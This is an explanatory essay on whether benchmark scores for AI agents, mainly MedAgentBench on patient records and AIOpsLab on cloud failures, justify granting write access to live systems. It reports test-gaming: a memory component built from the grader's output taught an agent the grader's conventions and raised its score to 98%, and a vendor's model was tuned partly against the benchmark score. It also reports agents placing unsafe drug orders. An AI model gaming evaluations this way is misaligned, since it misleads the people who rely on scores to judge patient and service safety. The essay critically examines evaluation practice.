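# Should agent evaluations decide whether AI systems are deployed in clinical records and cloud operations?

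## Agents that change live systems, and the argument from test scores to deployment

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, in a loop, until it finishes or stops. By 2026, large software companies were selling agents for work in hospital records and in cloud operations, the job of keeping online services running. A wrong action in either can do harm quickly, because the action can be a drug order or the restart of a server that customers are using.

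Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic or human grader. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks an agent passes in a single attempt (also written pass@1). MedAgentBench tests agents on patient records, and AIOpsLab tests them on cloud failures. A high success rate may or may not be enough reason to let an agent change a live system, meaning the records or infrastructure that real patients or customers depend on.

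### Agents, harnesses and write actions

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe the loop from the point of view of health-software companies, where both work. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it completes the task, hands it to a person or stops. In their example, a colonoscopy referral, an ordinary AI assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, contact the patient, offer slots, book one and send the preparation instructions. No person would take part unless the agent flagged a problem.

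A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent by supplying a prompt, tools, memory and limits. Microsoft's *AIOpsLab*, the post that introduced the benchmark, includes a code sample of a nearly minimal harness. A few lines of Python join the task description, the instructions and the list of permitted tools into one prompt, send it to GPT-4 with the latest state of the system, and return the model's text as the next action. A separate program checks that the action is a valid command, runs it and passes back the result. The sample run stops after ten steps.

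If any of those parts changes, the same model may solve a different share of the tasks, so a score measures the model and the harness together. Microsoft's researchers found, for instance, that freedom to run arbitrary shell commands made agents effective at troubleshooting, a result that reflects the tools as much as the model.

Some of an agent's actions only read data, while write actions change a record or a running system. If an agent misreads a chart and reports the wrong thing to a doctor, the doctor may notice before anything is changed, but an error the agent writes into the record is already in place when anyone looks. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) describes a review mode that separates the two kinds of action. In this mode, an agent with the right permissions can read freely but must ask for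 consent before it writes to the infrastructure. The separation is imperfect because the agent can still send emails and post to chat channels without that consent, and these actions also have effects outside the agent, such as when an email goes to the wrong person.

### Ordering a drug, restarting a service

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital software that holds patients' charts and takes clinicians' orders. When a doctor enters a drug order, the software routes it to the pharmacy and then to the nurse who gives the drug, so the patient can receive a dose within the hour.

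Programs read and write health records through a common standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a chart into typed units called resources, such as a Patient, an Observation (for example, a lab result) or a MedicationRequest (for example, a prescription). To look up a patient's latest kidney test, a program sends a GET request for the matching Observation. To order an antibiotic, it sends a POST request with a new MedicationRequest that names the patient, the drug and the dose. Both requests are short pieces of text. If the server checks only their format, it will accept an order for ten times the correct dose.

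Clinical AI products include tools that read patient records and tools that take a step toward writing to them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a reading tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. Epic, a large American vendor of health records, has an assistant called Art that drafts orders. In Epic's account of a follow-up visit after open heart surgery, Art drafted orders for the ointments and medications that the clinician had discussed with the patient, and left them for the clinician to review.

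Engineers build many online services out of microservices, small programs that each do one job (logging users in, taking payments) and call one another over a network. This makes the parts easier to change, but it also makes failures harder to trace because a fault in one program tends to show up as errors in another. In a sample session from AIOpsLab, the program that publishes posts on a mock social network logs many refused connections to the program that handles user accounts. The accounts program is running, so the agent infers that the problem is in the network or in the settings that one program uses to find another.

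Kubernetes is an open-source system that many companies use to run such programs across a pool of machines. It runs them in small units called pods, restarts pods that crash, and adds copies when traffic grows. An operator controls it with commands and configuration files, and a single line can restart or delete a service.

When a service fails, a person or an agent has to detect the failure, locate the faulty component, diagnose the cause, and mitigate the failure by taking actions that restore the service. AIOpsLab has a type of task for each of these four stages. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* divides the response slightly differently, into detection, investigation, recovery and prevention. Under either scheme, an agent can in principle diagnose the cause using only read access, but it needs to make changes to the system to restore the service.

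In a worked example from Microsoft, an alert at 3:47 in the morning reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, sees no recent software release, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, which an engineer approves or, in autonomous mode, the agent carries out immediately. Memory use drops to 42%, but the underlying cause presumably remains. According to Microsoft's documentation, a restart of this kind can also take a service down for an estimated 30 to 60 seconds. Other mitigations reconfigure the system. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its agent may recommend rolling back a code change or raising a database's write capacity.

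### How far such agents are in use

Hospitals are mostly at the stage of drafts and pilots. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* reports that, in a survey of senior executives at American health systems, 43% were piloting or testing agents, 3% had them in live workflows, and a third had no plans to explore them within one to two years. Stricker reports that in 2025 interviews by the research firm KLAS, 17 of more than 3,000 respondents mentioned agents, and one organization was actively using them. Both sets of figures predate most of this year's product launches, so the true share is probably higher now. Roberts and Kowalczyk also point out that administrative software that nobody classifies as clinical already has agent-like functions, and executives may not count those.

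In these launches, a clinician reviews the agent's work before an order is placed. In February, Oracle added a function that listens to the appointment and drafts prescriptions, lab tests and imaging orders for the physician to review and approve (Oracle, 2026). Epic is testing its redesigned office visit, which includes the drafting assistant, in a pilot that is very small for a company of its size. The pilot began on August 3 with four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, and Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reports five more physicians elsewhere.

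Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications, and so can agents that hospitals build with Epic's tools, according to Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Epic's representative did not specify which clinical functions those agents will reach, so nobody outside the company can yet tell how much data they will be able to write. A developer at the same event said that software operating the ordinary user interface can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an official connection allows.

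The closest thing to an agent with prescribing power is an AI system in Utah from the company Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions under a program the state approved in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first of its kind in the country. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. The program was still in that first phase when Fierce Healthcare published *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

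Cloud operations are well ahead. Microsoft made its Azure SRE Agent generally available in March 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*), and it reports more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. These are the seller's own figures, and they do not include how many mitigations failed or made matters worse, or what share an engineer approved first. InfoQ (2026) reported the general release of Amazon's competing DevOps Agent in April. Amazon has since renamed it Ops Agent, and AWS now advertises that it acts on a customer's infrastructure once the customer approves the exact operation.

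Google has gone further in its own operations, where agents investigate incidents and in some cases mitigate them autonomously, according to Malesevic and Heiser in *AI in SRE*. A longer Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, also in *AI in SRE*, sets out a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent manages an entire incident. The most important step here is from L2 to L3, where the agent no longer needs a person's approval for specific, well-defined actions.

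Across the wider industry, 18% of respondents to the SRE Report 2026 said their organization had implemented agents, and 38% planned to within a year, according to the monitoring company LogicMonitor. The comparison between that 18% and the hospitals' 3% is only rough, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

### Four uses of an evaluation

People run evaluations for different reasons, and a score can be perfectly good for one purpose and useless for another.

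Comparing models is the least demanding use of an evaluation. A grader that is equally lenient with every agent inflates all the scores but leaves the ranking unchanged. AIOpsLab calls for something close to this use, a framework for "building, testing, comparing, and improving" agents, and does not mention certifying them for production in that list.

A benchmark can also screen out weak agents. An agent that cannot find the right patient in a tidy simulated chart is unlikely to manage in a messy real one, so a bad score is a fair reason to reject it, provided the test is no harder than the job. An agent that passes still needs further examination, because passing does not show that it can do the real job.

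Deciding on deployment from the score alone requires far more of the benchmark than ranking systems does, because the level of the score has to be meaningful outside the benchmark. If a hospital grants write access to any system that scores at least 95%, that threshold has to predict something about the next thousand orders on its wards. The lenient grader that did no harm to the ranking is now a serious problem because it inflates the score.

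The score can instead be one piece of evidence among several, alongside, for example, a silent trial, in which staff run the agent on real cases and record its outputs without acting on them. Google takes roughly this approach. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe nightly evaluations on recent real incidents, which new releases of an agent must pass. A proposed rollback counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Even with this strict grading, a new agent initially needs human approval to act, and a separate control system checks each action before it takes effect. If the evaluation is wrong, these further checks may reveal it.

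### The argument from score to write access

It is the third of these uses, the score as sole ground for deployment, that needs a real argument behind it. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The grader passes only correct work.
2. The test resembles the live system.
3. The measured rate will hold over many repeated uses.
4. The remaining failures are tolerable in kind and number.
5. The agent deployed is the agent tested.

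Therefore the agent may write to the live system.

The argument depends on all five premises. Even perfect grading can't make up for a test that doesn't resemble work on a hospital ward. If a premise is false, we can't conclude from the score that the agent is safe enough, but that doesn't mean the agent is dangerous. The premises can also hold to different degrees, so permission to book appointments can rest on weaker versions of them than permission to order opioids.

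Everything else in an evaluation depends on the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. A grader that looks only at the final answer will pass an agent that acted recklessly to reach it or left behind a side effect, a change the task did not call for. Roberts and Kowalczyk want evaluators to ask whether the agent completed the right workflow, with permitted actions and under the organization's policy, which is much harder to grade than an answer.

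Nearly all the testing happens in copies of live systems, and the worry is that these may not resemble the real systems closely enough. Ardic (2026) reviewed the literature on clinical agents in November and found mostly technical validation and proofs of concept, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. In the cloud, engineers also change production systems all the time, so copies can become outdated.

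Repeating each task matters because a single attempt per task cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same 5% of tasks from one that unpredictably fails any task one time in twenty. Both have a 95% success rate. A hospital could use the first agent by routing the tasks it fails to people, but with the second it would not know which orders to check.

Which failures are tolerable depends partly on their severity, meaning how much harm they do. In a success rate, a clumsy note and a lethal dose each count as one failure. The severity of the same action can also change with circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues observe that taking a group of machines out of service may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk during a regional peak in traffic. Nor can a benchmark determine how many failures are tolerable, so someone responsible for the patients or the service has to decide.

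Products already on sale strain the seemingly easy premise that the deployed agent is the one that was tested. Microsoft advertises that its agent builds a knowledge base from every interaction, and AWS that its agent improves with each task as it reviews past investigations. Memory is part of the harness, so after six months of incidents the agent with write access is no longer quite the one that was tested. Without a new test, its owner has only the vendor's claim that the change was an improvement.

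## How MedAgentBench tests agents on patient records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do routine work inside a health record, such as finding a lab result or placing an order. Most earlier medical tests of language models posed exam questions, which a model can answer without opening a patient's chart. The Stanford University team gave each model a simulated record system, software tools and a written instruction, then graded what the model did.

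### Patients, tasks and tools

The charts belong to 100 real patients in Stanford's research database, with identities removed and dates shifted. The Stanford ML Group, which hosts the project's website, counts 785,207 records in them, an average of nearly 8,000 per patient. About 563,000 are observations such as lab results and vital signs, about 22,000 are medication orders, and the rest are procedures and diagnoses. An agent can't read a chart that large in full, so it has to search for what it needs, as it would in a hospital. The data do not include doctors' and nurses' notes, which contain much of what a clinician knows about a patient.

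Two physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks. The tasks fall into 10 categories with a single template each, and the 30 versions of a template differ mainly in the patient, so they provide less statistical evidence than 300 independent tasks would. Half the templates only ask for information, such as a patient's age or average blood sugar over the past day. The other half can require the agent to enter a blood pressure reading, a referral to an orthopedic surgeon, or a drug order.

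The agent can call nine functions, each corresponding to a type of FHIR request. Six search the records for patients, lab results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures or medication orders. The other three create entries for vital signs, medication orders and service requests (the FHIR resource that covers lab tests and referrals). No function changes or deletes an existing entry.

Each task comes with context, such as the current date and time, the codes for the relevant tests and drugs, and any dosing rules. The model replies with a GET request, a POST request or a final message with its answer. The harness returns a result, and the cycle repeats for at most eight rounds. Every model gets one attempt at each task.

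### The potassium task

The heart needs potassium within a narrow range. Too little or too much can disturb its rhythm, and a large excess can stop it. In one of the ten templates, the agent should check a patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium. It should pair that order with a blood test at eight the next morning. The context provided with the task sets the threshold at 3.5 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L) and the dose at 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below that.

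Suppose the patient's latest potassium level is 3.2. That is 0.3 below the threshold of 3.5, so at 10 mEq per 0.1, the dose is 30 mEq. The agent should send a GET request for the patient's potassium results and pick out the newest. It should then POST a MedicationRequest for 30 mEq of oral potassium, POST a ServiceRequest for a potassium test at 8:00 the next day, and finish. If the level is 3.5 or higher, it should POST nothing.

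The grader for this template is a short program that looks up the potassium level, calculates the dose, and compares the agent's requests with the correct ones. The requests must name the right patient and drug code, specify 30 mEq, mark the order as active, and schedule the right test at the right time. If any field is wrong, the agent fails the whole task.

A doctor or pharmacist would want to know more before giving the same 30 mEq. They would look for a recent kidney test first, because failing kidneys clear potassium poorly and an ordinary dose can push the level dangerously high. Some common blood pressure drugs also raise potassium. If magnesium is low, potassium may not recover until someone treats the low magnesium. A colleague may already have ordered potassium since the blood was drawn. The instruction also sets no limit on how old the most recent level can be, so an agent that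 follows it literally could dose a patient on a result from months ago. The formula has no maximum dose, so at a level of 2.5 it gives 100 mEq, which a clinician would normally split into several doses, perhaps giving some by vein with the patient on a heart monitor.

An agent could look some of this up in the test charts, but doing so would not improve its score. An agent that found signs of kidney failure and left the decision to a doctor would fail the task, because the grader requires an order whenever potassium is low. Many hospitals let nurses replace potassium using a similar table, but those protocols usually exclude patients with poor kidney function, and the template does not.

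The premise that the grader passes only correct work holds here only in a narrow sense. The grader checks whether the work matches the written instruction, not whether the instruction was right for this patient. The potassium task is a good example of why Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, call for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as the final output.

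### Orders that never reach the record

MedAgentBench runs the agent's GET requests on a working FHIR server but never runs its POST requests, which matters to anyone considering giving an agent write access. When the agent sends an order, the harness returns a success message, saves a copy of the request for the grader to inspect later, and leaves the patient's record unchanged.

Orders don't take effect in MedAgentBench, which keeps tasks from interfering with each other. All the tasks share one server, so a potassium order from one task would otherwise still be in the chart when another task, or the next model, involved the same patient. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test, avoids the problem by giving each task its own server, loaded with that patient's record.

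The shortcut probably matters little for a simple entry. If a request to record a blood pressure has the right patient, numbers and time, a working server will store it correctly. But a live server can reject an order, and the agent then has to notice and fix the order. A connection can drop after the server has stored an order but before it confirms, so a second try creates a duplicate. Hospital software may also respond with a warning about an interaction with another drug. An agent that is told "success" every time never faces these situations, so its score can't reflect how well it handles them.

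The grader can still catch an unwanted order because it reads the log of requests. But agents never change the chart, so the grader cannot check the chart for the order's effects. A MedAgentBench score therefore measures how well an agent composes orders, not what those orders do to a record.

The agent also bypasses the screens that clinicians use. HealthRex, a research group that includes MedAgentBench's senior author, Jonathan Chen, has a simulated record interface called *SimEHR*. It was motivated by the criticism that tests of this kind give the model clean information that somebody has already gathered.

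### The first scores

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best overall, passing 209 of 300 tasks (69.67%). It passed 85.33% of the reading tasks and 54.00% of the writing tasks.

All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difference between reading and writing scores is still instructive. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth overall with 62.00%, but it scored highest on writing with 71.33%, 17 points ahead of Claude. A hospital that used the overall scores to choose an agent for placing orders would have passed over the model that was best at writing.

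Many of the failures were formatting errors. The models had to write each request as raw text in an exact format, and the grader required an exact format for answers too, so a model could make the right medical decision and still fail. It is hard to say how much these failures should count. A server will usually reject a badly formed order, so they are more a nuisance than a danger, and a better harness can prevent most of them. But they do mean that the early scores understate the models' knowledge of the tasks.

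Jiang and colleagues report no score for clinicians on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether a busy junior doctor given the same instructions would score above or below 69.67%, or any of the higher scores since.

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Kameron Black, a physician and MedAgentBench co-author, said that people need to know how often these agents make errors, and of what type, before anyone uses them. The researchers did not present the benchmark as permission to deploy, but Black was optimistic and thought that with careful design and consent it would be feasible to start moving such tools into pilots.

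### A better harness for GPT-4.1

The follow-up, *MedAgentBench v2*, is a paper for the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026 by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, including Black, Jiang and Jonathan Chen. They rebuilt the harness around OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Instead of writing raw requests, the agent called a function such as "create a medication request" and filled in the fields, and the function handled the formatting. The team also added a calculator and a finishing tool that enforced the right type of answer. A new system prompt told the agent to restate each instruction, plan the steps and check every condition before acting, and it included a few examples of well-formed and badly formed answers.

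This agent passed 91.0% of the original 300 tasks. Depending on the type of task, the average run took 8 to 21 seconds and cost 1.4 to 6.7 cents.

The comparison with 69.67% reflects a change of model as well as a change of harness, since GPT-4.1 was not among the 12 models in the first paper. The harness clearly accounts for some of the gain. For example, results on the template that requires an average improved a lot once the agent had a calculator.

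The team also designed the new harness after studying how agents had failed on these same tasks, and its prompt reflects this. It includes a guideline that in an instruction of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", the agent should normally treat Z as conditional too. The potassium instruction has exactly this form. The sample answers in the prompt also follow the benchmark's own conventions, including −1 for missing data. This is not improper, and a hospital's engineers would tune an agent to their own work in much the same way. But it means the 91% score doesn't show how well the agent would handle the unfamiliar tasks it will meet once deployed.

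### A memory built from the grader's output

Chen and colleagues then added a memory component, and the success rate rose to 98%. This result is striking, but it is the least trustworthy of those published on this benchmark.

The memory is a set of corrections in the agent's system prompt. When the agent fails a task, a language model writes a correction of one to three sentences, and the harness adds it to the prompt for all later tasks. The model receives the task, the agent's response, the current prompt and the grader's output. Its instructions are to think about "what the evaluation function tests" and to write something that will make the agent get the task right the next time it appears.

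Another of the ten templates asks for a patient's last HbA1c result (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and tells the agent to order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some patients have no HbA1c result at all, and the instruction doesn't cover that case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reasonably treat a missing result as an old one and order the test, or conclude that the condition is not met and do nothing. The grader accepts only the first reading. After some failures, the agent's memory included an instruction to treat a missing result as equivalent to one more than a year old, and the agent went on to pass every task of this type. It had learned which of two defensible readings the grader uses, but presumably understood diabetes care no better than before.

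The method has some merit, because hospitals have local conventions and an agent that couldn't learn them would be tiresome to work with. Chen and colleagues compare the agent to a new employee who improves with feedback. But a ward has no evaluation function to identify the agent's mistakes. Somebody has to notice each mistake, work out what should have happened and write it down, and the agent forms no memory of a mistake that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues say that physicians would have to supervise what the agent learns, and that each memory should be traceable to a particular correction.

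How the team split the tasks doesn't help much either. They created the memories from five failed tasks in each category and tested on the rest. But the test tasks use the same templates, so a correction from one HbA1c task applies directly to the next.

It is also unclear whether the 98% excludes the tasks that produced the memories. The paper gives a success rate of 96.67% for the four templates that need the most tool calls, which is exactly 116 out of 120, the full number of tasks in those templates. This suggests that the final score includes tasks whose grading had already informed the memories. If the team did exclude those tasks, they removed only failures, which would raise the score even without any learning. The agent without memory failed 27 tasks, and removing 10 of them would take its score from 91% to 94% (273 out of 290).

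After Chen and colleagues added the memory about HbA1c, the agent also stopped making its usual mistake on the potassium task, which the memory didn't mention. They take this as a sign that the agent had learned how these users phrase conditional instructions. They may be right, but the evidence is a rerun of one template.

The paper describes the potassium mistake in two ways. In one passage, the agent ordered the follow-up blood test even when the patient's potassium was normal, and the authors concede that a person might also misread "pair this order". In another, the agent ordered replacement potassium regardless of the patient's level. The grader counts either error as one failed task, although the first leads to an unnecessary blood draw and the second could seriously harm the patient.

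### New tasks, and two missed drug orders

The same paper contains a better test of the agent, for which the team wrote 300 new tasks, again 30 versions each of 10 types. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two patients' full records, the list of tools and ten of the original tasks, and o3 proposed candidates. Black rated these on clinical relevance and other criteria and chose ten. A co-author who had not seen the new tasks then ran the unchanged agent on them.

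The new task types are closer to what a hospital might want from an agent. In one, the agent must check that every patient on an opioid also has an order for naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. In another, it must find urinary catheters that have been in place for more than 48 hours and request their removal. In a third, it must follow a protocol for an underactive thyroid, in which the right action depends on two hormone levels and the time between high results.

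The agent passed 266 of the 300 new tasks, or 88.67%. Of the paper's three scores, this is the best indication of how the agent would do on work its designers had not seen. It is respectable, and only a little below the 91%. It may still be somewhat too high, because the new tasks use the same tools and style as the old ones, and the team deliberately made them less ambiguous. Chen and colleagues write that clinical agents need to be more than 95% accurate, and their only score above that relied on the grader's output.

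Two of the errors MedAgentBench describes involve drug orders that should have been stopped. In the first, the agent had to find duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and discontinue the older one, because a patient who receives both can bleed. The agent did not discontinue it, although it could have done so by issuing a MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "canceled" or "completed".

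That expected answer is a little doubtful. Under the FHIR standard, a POST request creates a new entry without changing existing ones, and software normally cancels an order by updating the original. On a live server, an agent that gave the expected answer might add a canceled heparin order to the chart while the old one stayed active. A test that checks only the request, and not the resulting record, cannot detect this.

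In the second case, the agent had to stop drugs that prolong the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat. An overly long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The agent canceled one order for ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug, but missed a second that had no drug code and named the drug only in free text. Real charts contain many entries like this. Chen and colleagues conclude that in real use the agent should only recommend starting or stopping a drug, and a physician should decide.

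Flaws in the test caused some of the other failures. One new task asks for a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and the past 12 hours. For patients with no readings, the agent answered −1 but the grader required −1 twice, so the task counted as failed. The team had also capped the agent's searches at 200 results to save money, while the grader could use up to 5,000, so the agent sometimes failed because it lacked data the grader had. A success rate can therefore be too low as well as too high, and someone has to read the individual failures to find out which.

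Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the instructions in both sets of tasks are far more explicit than what clinicians write. A doctor might say "go run some labs" and expect a colleague to know which ones, whereas the benchmark supplies the codes, thresholds and conditions. The system prompt also tells the agent that everything it needs is in the record and that it must not ask clarifying questions. This makes automatic grading possible, but it prevents the agent from asking what the doctor meant by the HbA1c instruction, as a sensible person would.

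### Scores of newer models

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* announced new healthcare tools and cited MedAgentBench as part of its evidence of progress, on the grounds that performance in detailed simulations "correlates most closely to real-world usefulness". Buntz (2026), in *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3% and notes that the benchmark consists of well-defined tasks with verifiable answers. The announcement lacks the data a buyer would need on how closely such scores correlate with results in hospitals.

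The fullest set of recent scores comes from *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compares three leading general models with a medical model that the company Actava AI built on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. The scores come from the company itself, which has an interest in promoting its model. The evaluation used a simpler set of three functions for reading, writing and finishing, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. As in the original benchmark, the harness records write requests without carrying them out.

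| System | Overall score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.67% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, new harness | 91.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, new harness and memory | 98.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3% | Buntz |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | *Cura 1T* |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | *Cura 1T* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | *Cura 1T* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | *Cura 1T* |
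| Cura 1T | 94.0% | *Cura 1T* |

Stronger general models have come out since and would presumably do at least as well. The benchmark now barely separates the leading models. Cura 1T beats Claude Opus 4.8 by one task out of 300.

Some of the improvement in Actava's model probably came from learning this test's conventions. Kimi K2.6 often identified the right clinical action but left out a required field or used a wrong code. In one task, it marked an orthopedic referral as "routine" and failed because the grader accepts only "stat", meaning immediate, although the urgency of a referral is ordinarily a matter of clinical judgment. Actava trained the model on synthetic examples of the same kinds of write request, with other patients. It kept the benchmark's own tasks out of the training data, but it kept or discarded each round of training partly according to the benchmark score.

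At one stage a version of the model reached 97.3%, but customers can't get that version. The one Actava released scores 94.0% because it also had to do well on other medical tests. Actava's researchers write that "strong scores do not establish safety for unsupervised clinical use".

GPT-5.5 scores 89.4% on MedAgentBench but 46.3% on a more demanding clinical test whose results HealthRex publishes, which is evidence that high scores on MedAgentBench do not carry over to harder work. It is also unclear what kinds of tasks the general models still fail on MedAgentBench, because *Cura 1T* gives only a total score for each one and does not separate reading from writing. Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 19 of 300 tasks, and those failures could all be answers in the wrong format or all be wrong drug orders.

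## How AIOpsLab tests agents on cloud failures

AIOpsLab starts a small online service, breaks it on purpose, and tests whether an agent can find or repair the fault. Researchers at Microsoft built it with colleagues at the University of Illinois, Berkeley and the Indian Institute of Science. They first thought of replaying old incidents from a company's files, but Microsoft's slides for a 2025 conference talk list this as an idea that does not work. Companies keep such records private, and a recording contains only the results of the commands engineers ran at the time, so it can't show what would happen if an agent tried something else.

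### A live service with a planted fault

For each problem, a program called the orchestrator deploys an application on Kubernetes. The original suite uses a hotel booking site and a social network made of 28 microservices, both from an academic collection. The orchestrator then injects a fault, and a traffic generator sends requests to the application so that the fault has visible effects. In one code sample from Microsoft's paper on the benchmark, the generator sends 100 requests a second for ten seconds. It can also replay traffic recorded in industry.

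Monitoring tools collect three kinds of data while the application runs. Logs are the messages each program writes, metrics are measurements such as memory use, and traces record the path of a request from one program to the next. The agent has a function for fetching each of these and a fourth for running shell commands. It also receives a description of the problem and instructions for submitting an answer.

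The agent acts on the application only through the orchestrator, which checks each action and runs it with its own privileged access. Shell commands go through a security filter first. Write actions take effect, so a bad command can break a service that was working. In MedAgentBench, by contrast, an order doesn't change the chart.

### Task, context and expected solution

AIOpsLab defines a problem as a triple P = ⟨T, C, S⟩, where T is the task, C the context and S the expected solution. The context is a pair, C = ⟨E, I⟩. E is the environment, which consists of the application, fault and traffic settings that the orchestrator does not disclose to the agent. I is the information the agent can get from the problem description or by querying the logs, metrics and traces.

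The tasks come in four levels:

- **Detection:** answer yes or no to whether the system has a fault.
- **Localization:** name the faulty component.
- **Root cause analysis:** name the layer of the system that the fault affects, and the type of fault.
- **Mitigation:** repair the system.

Each level is a separate problem with its own session, even when the underlying fault is the same. An agent that localizes a fault in one session does not carry the finding into the session where it has to repair that fault. The scores therefore don't show how often an agent could take one incident from alarm to repair, as an autonomous agent would have to do.

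The fault library has two groups. Symptomatic faults, such as a crashed pod or lost network packets, have no underlying cause to find, so they appear only at the detection and localization levels. Functional faults have a specific cause that an agent can diagnose and fix, and they appear at all four levels. Five of the seven functional faults prevent a program from connecting to its database or to another service: missing credentials, a wrong port number, revoked privileges, a deleted database user and a bug in the connection code. The other two leave a service with no running copy, because someone scaled it to zero or assigned it to a machine that does not exist.

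All seven are plausible mistakes, but each immediately stops something from working. The list contains no slow memory leaks and no faults that corrupt data while every program keeps running. Those are the cases in which a repair can look successful when it isn't.

### One fault from injection to repair

The hotel site has a service called Geo, which handles locations and stores its data in its own MongoDB database. In the revoked-credentials problems, the fault injector runs a script that removes the administrator privileges on that database. The database keeps running, but when traffic arrives and Geo tries to read from it, the database rejects the request and errors appear in Geo's logs.

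At the detection level, the agent only has to answer "yes". Localization is harder because the errors come from the Geo service but the fault is in the database behind it, so an agent that stops at the first service with errors will name the wrong one. To identify the root cause, the agent has to place the fault at the application level and choose its type, which here is presumably an operation error (someone ran a command they shouldn't have) rather than a misconfiguration.

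To repair the fault, an agent would have to open a shell in the database's pod, restore the privileges, and check that Geo can read its data again, perhaps after a restart. AIOpsLab has a function that does the same for its own cleanup, so a correct repair exists. A mitigation problem counts as solved if the system works again, whichever commands the agent used.

### The 2025 results

The team tested four agents, all now obsolete, on the first benchmark suite, which had 48 problems. Two were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with little more than shell access. The third used ReAct, a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The fourth was Flash, an agent designed for cloud incidents. The team wrote a simplified version of Flash because the original was not public.

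Flash had the best overall score on AIOpsLab, 59.32%. It scored 100% on detection and 54.55% on mitigation, compared with mitigation scores of 36.36% for ReAct, 27.27% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-3.5. Many of the failures came from basic mistakes. GPT-3.5 would send a malformed command, apologize, and send nearly the same command again, up to 14 times in a 20-step attempt. Agents also printed whole files of metrics into their own context, which left little room for other information. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the breakdown of the score is now more interesting than the total.

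### What the 59.32% contains

The paper reports only percentages, but readers can work out the counts from its tables. No whole number of passes out of 48 gives 59.32%, since 28 passes would be 58.33% and 29 would be 60.42%.

AIOpsLab has 48 problems, with 13 for detection, 13 for localization, 11 for root cause and 11 for mitigation. Seven functional faults supply 44 of them, 11 at each of the four levels. The two symptomatic faults supply the other four, two for detection and two for localization. Each root-cause problem requires two answers, the layer and the type, so counting each answer separately gives 22 root-cause items and a total of 59.

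The percentages for each level then convert into whole numbers. Localization has two published scores, one for the agent's first answer and one that gives credit if the right component is among its top three. Only the top-three score converts into whole numbers.

| Agent | Detection (of 13) | Localization, top three (of 13) | Root cause (of 22) | Mitigation (of 11) | Total (of 59) | Published score |
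|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 13 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 59.32% |
| ReAct | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 | 55.93% |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 29 | 49.15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 15.25% |

These counts are a reconstruction, since the paper does not publish them. They reproduce all four overall scores to the second decimal, which would be very unlikely if they were wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also supports the reconstruction. It tested a new agent on an enlarged AIOpsLab suite of 86 problems, and its tables list 32 for detection, 28 for localization, 26 for root cause and 13 for mitigation. Those add up to 99, and the total is 86 only if the 26 root-cause items are two answers to each of 13 problems.

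Flash got 35 of 59 items right overall, but only six of the 35 were repairs. Mitigation makes up 19% of the items, about half the share of root-cause questions, so an agent that answered every question correctly but never fixed anything would score 81%. The relevant result for deciding whether to grant write access is Flash's 6 of 11 on mitigation, and 11 items are too few to estimate the true rate closely.

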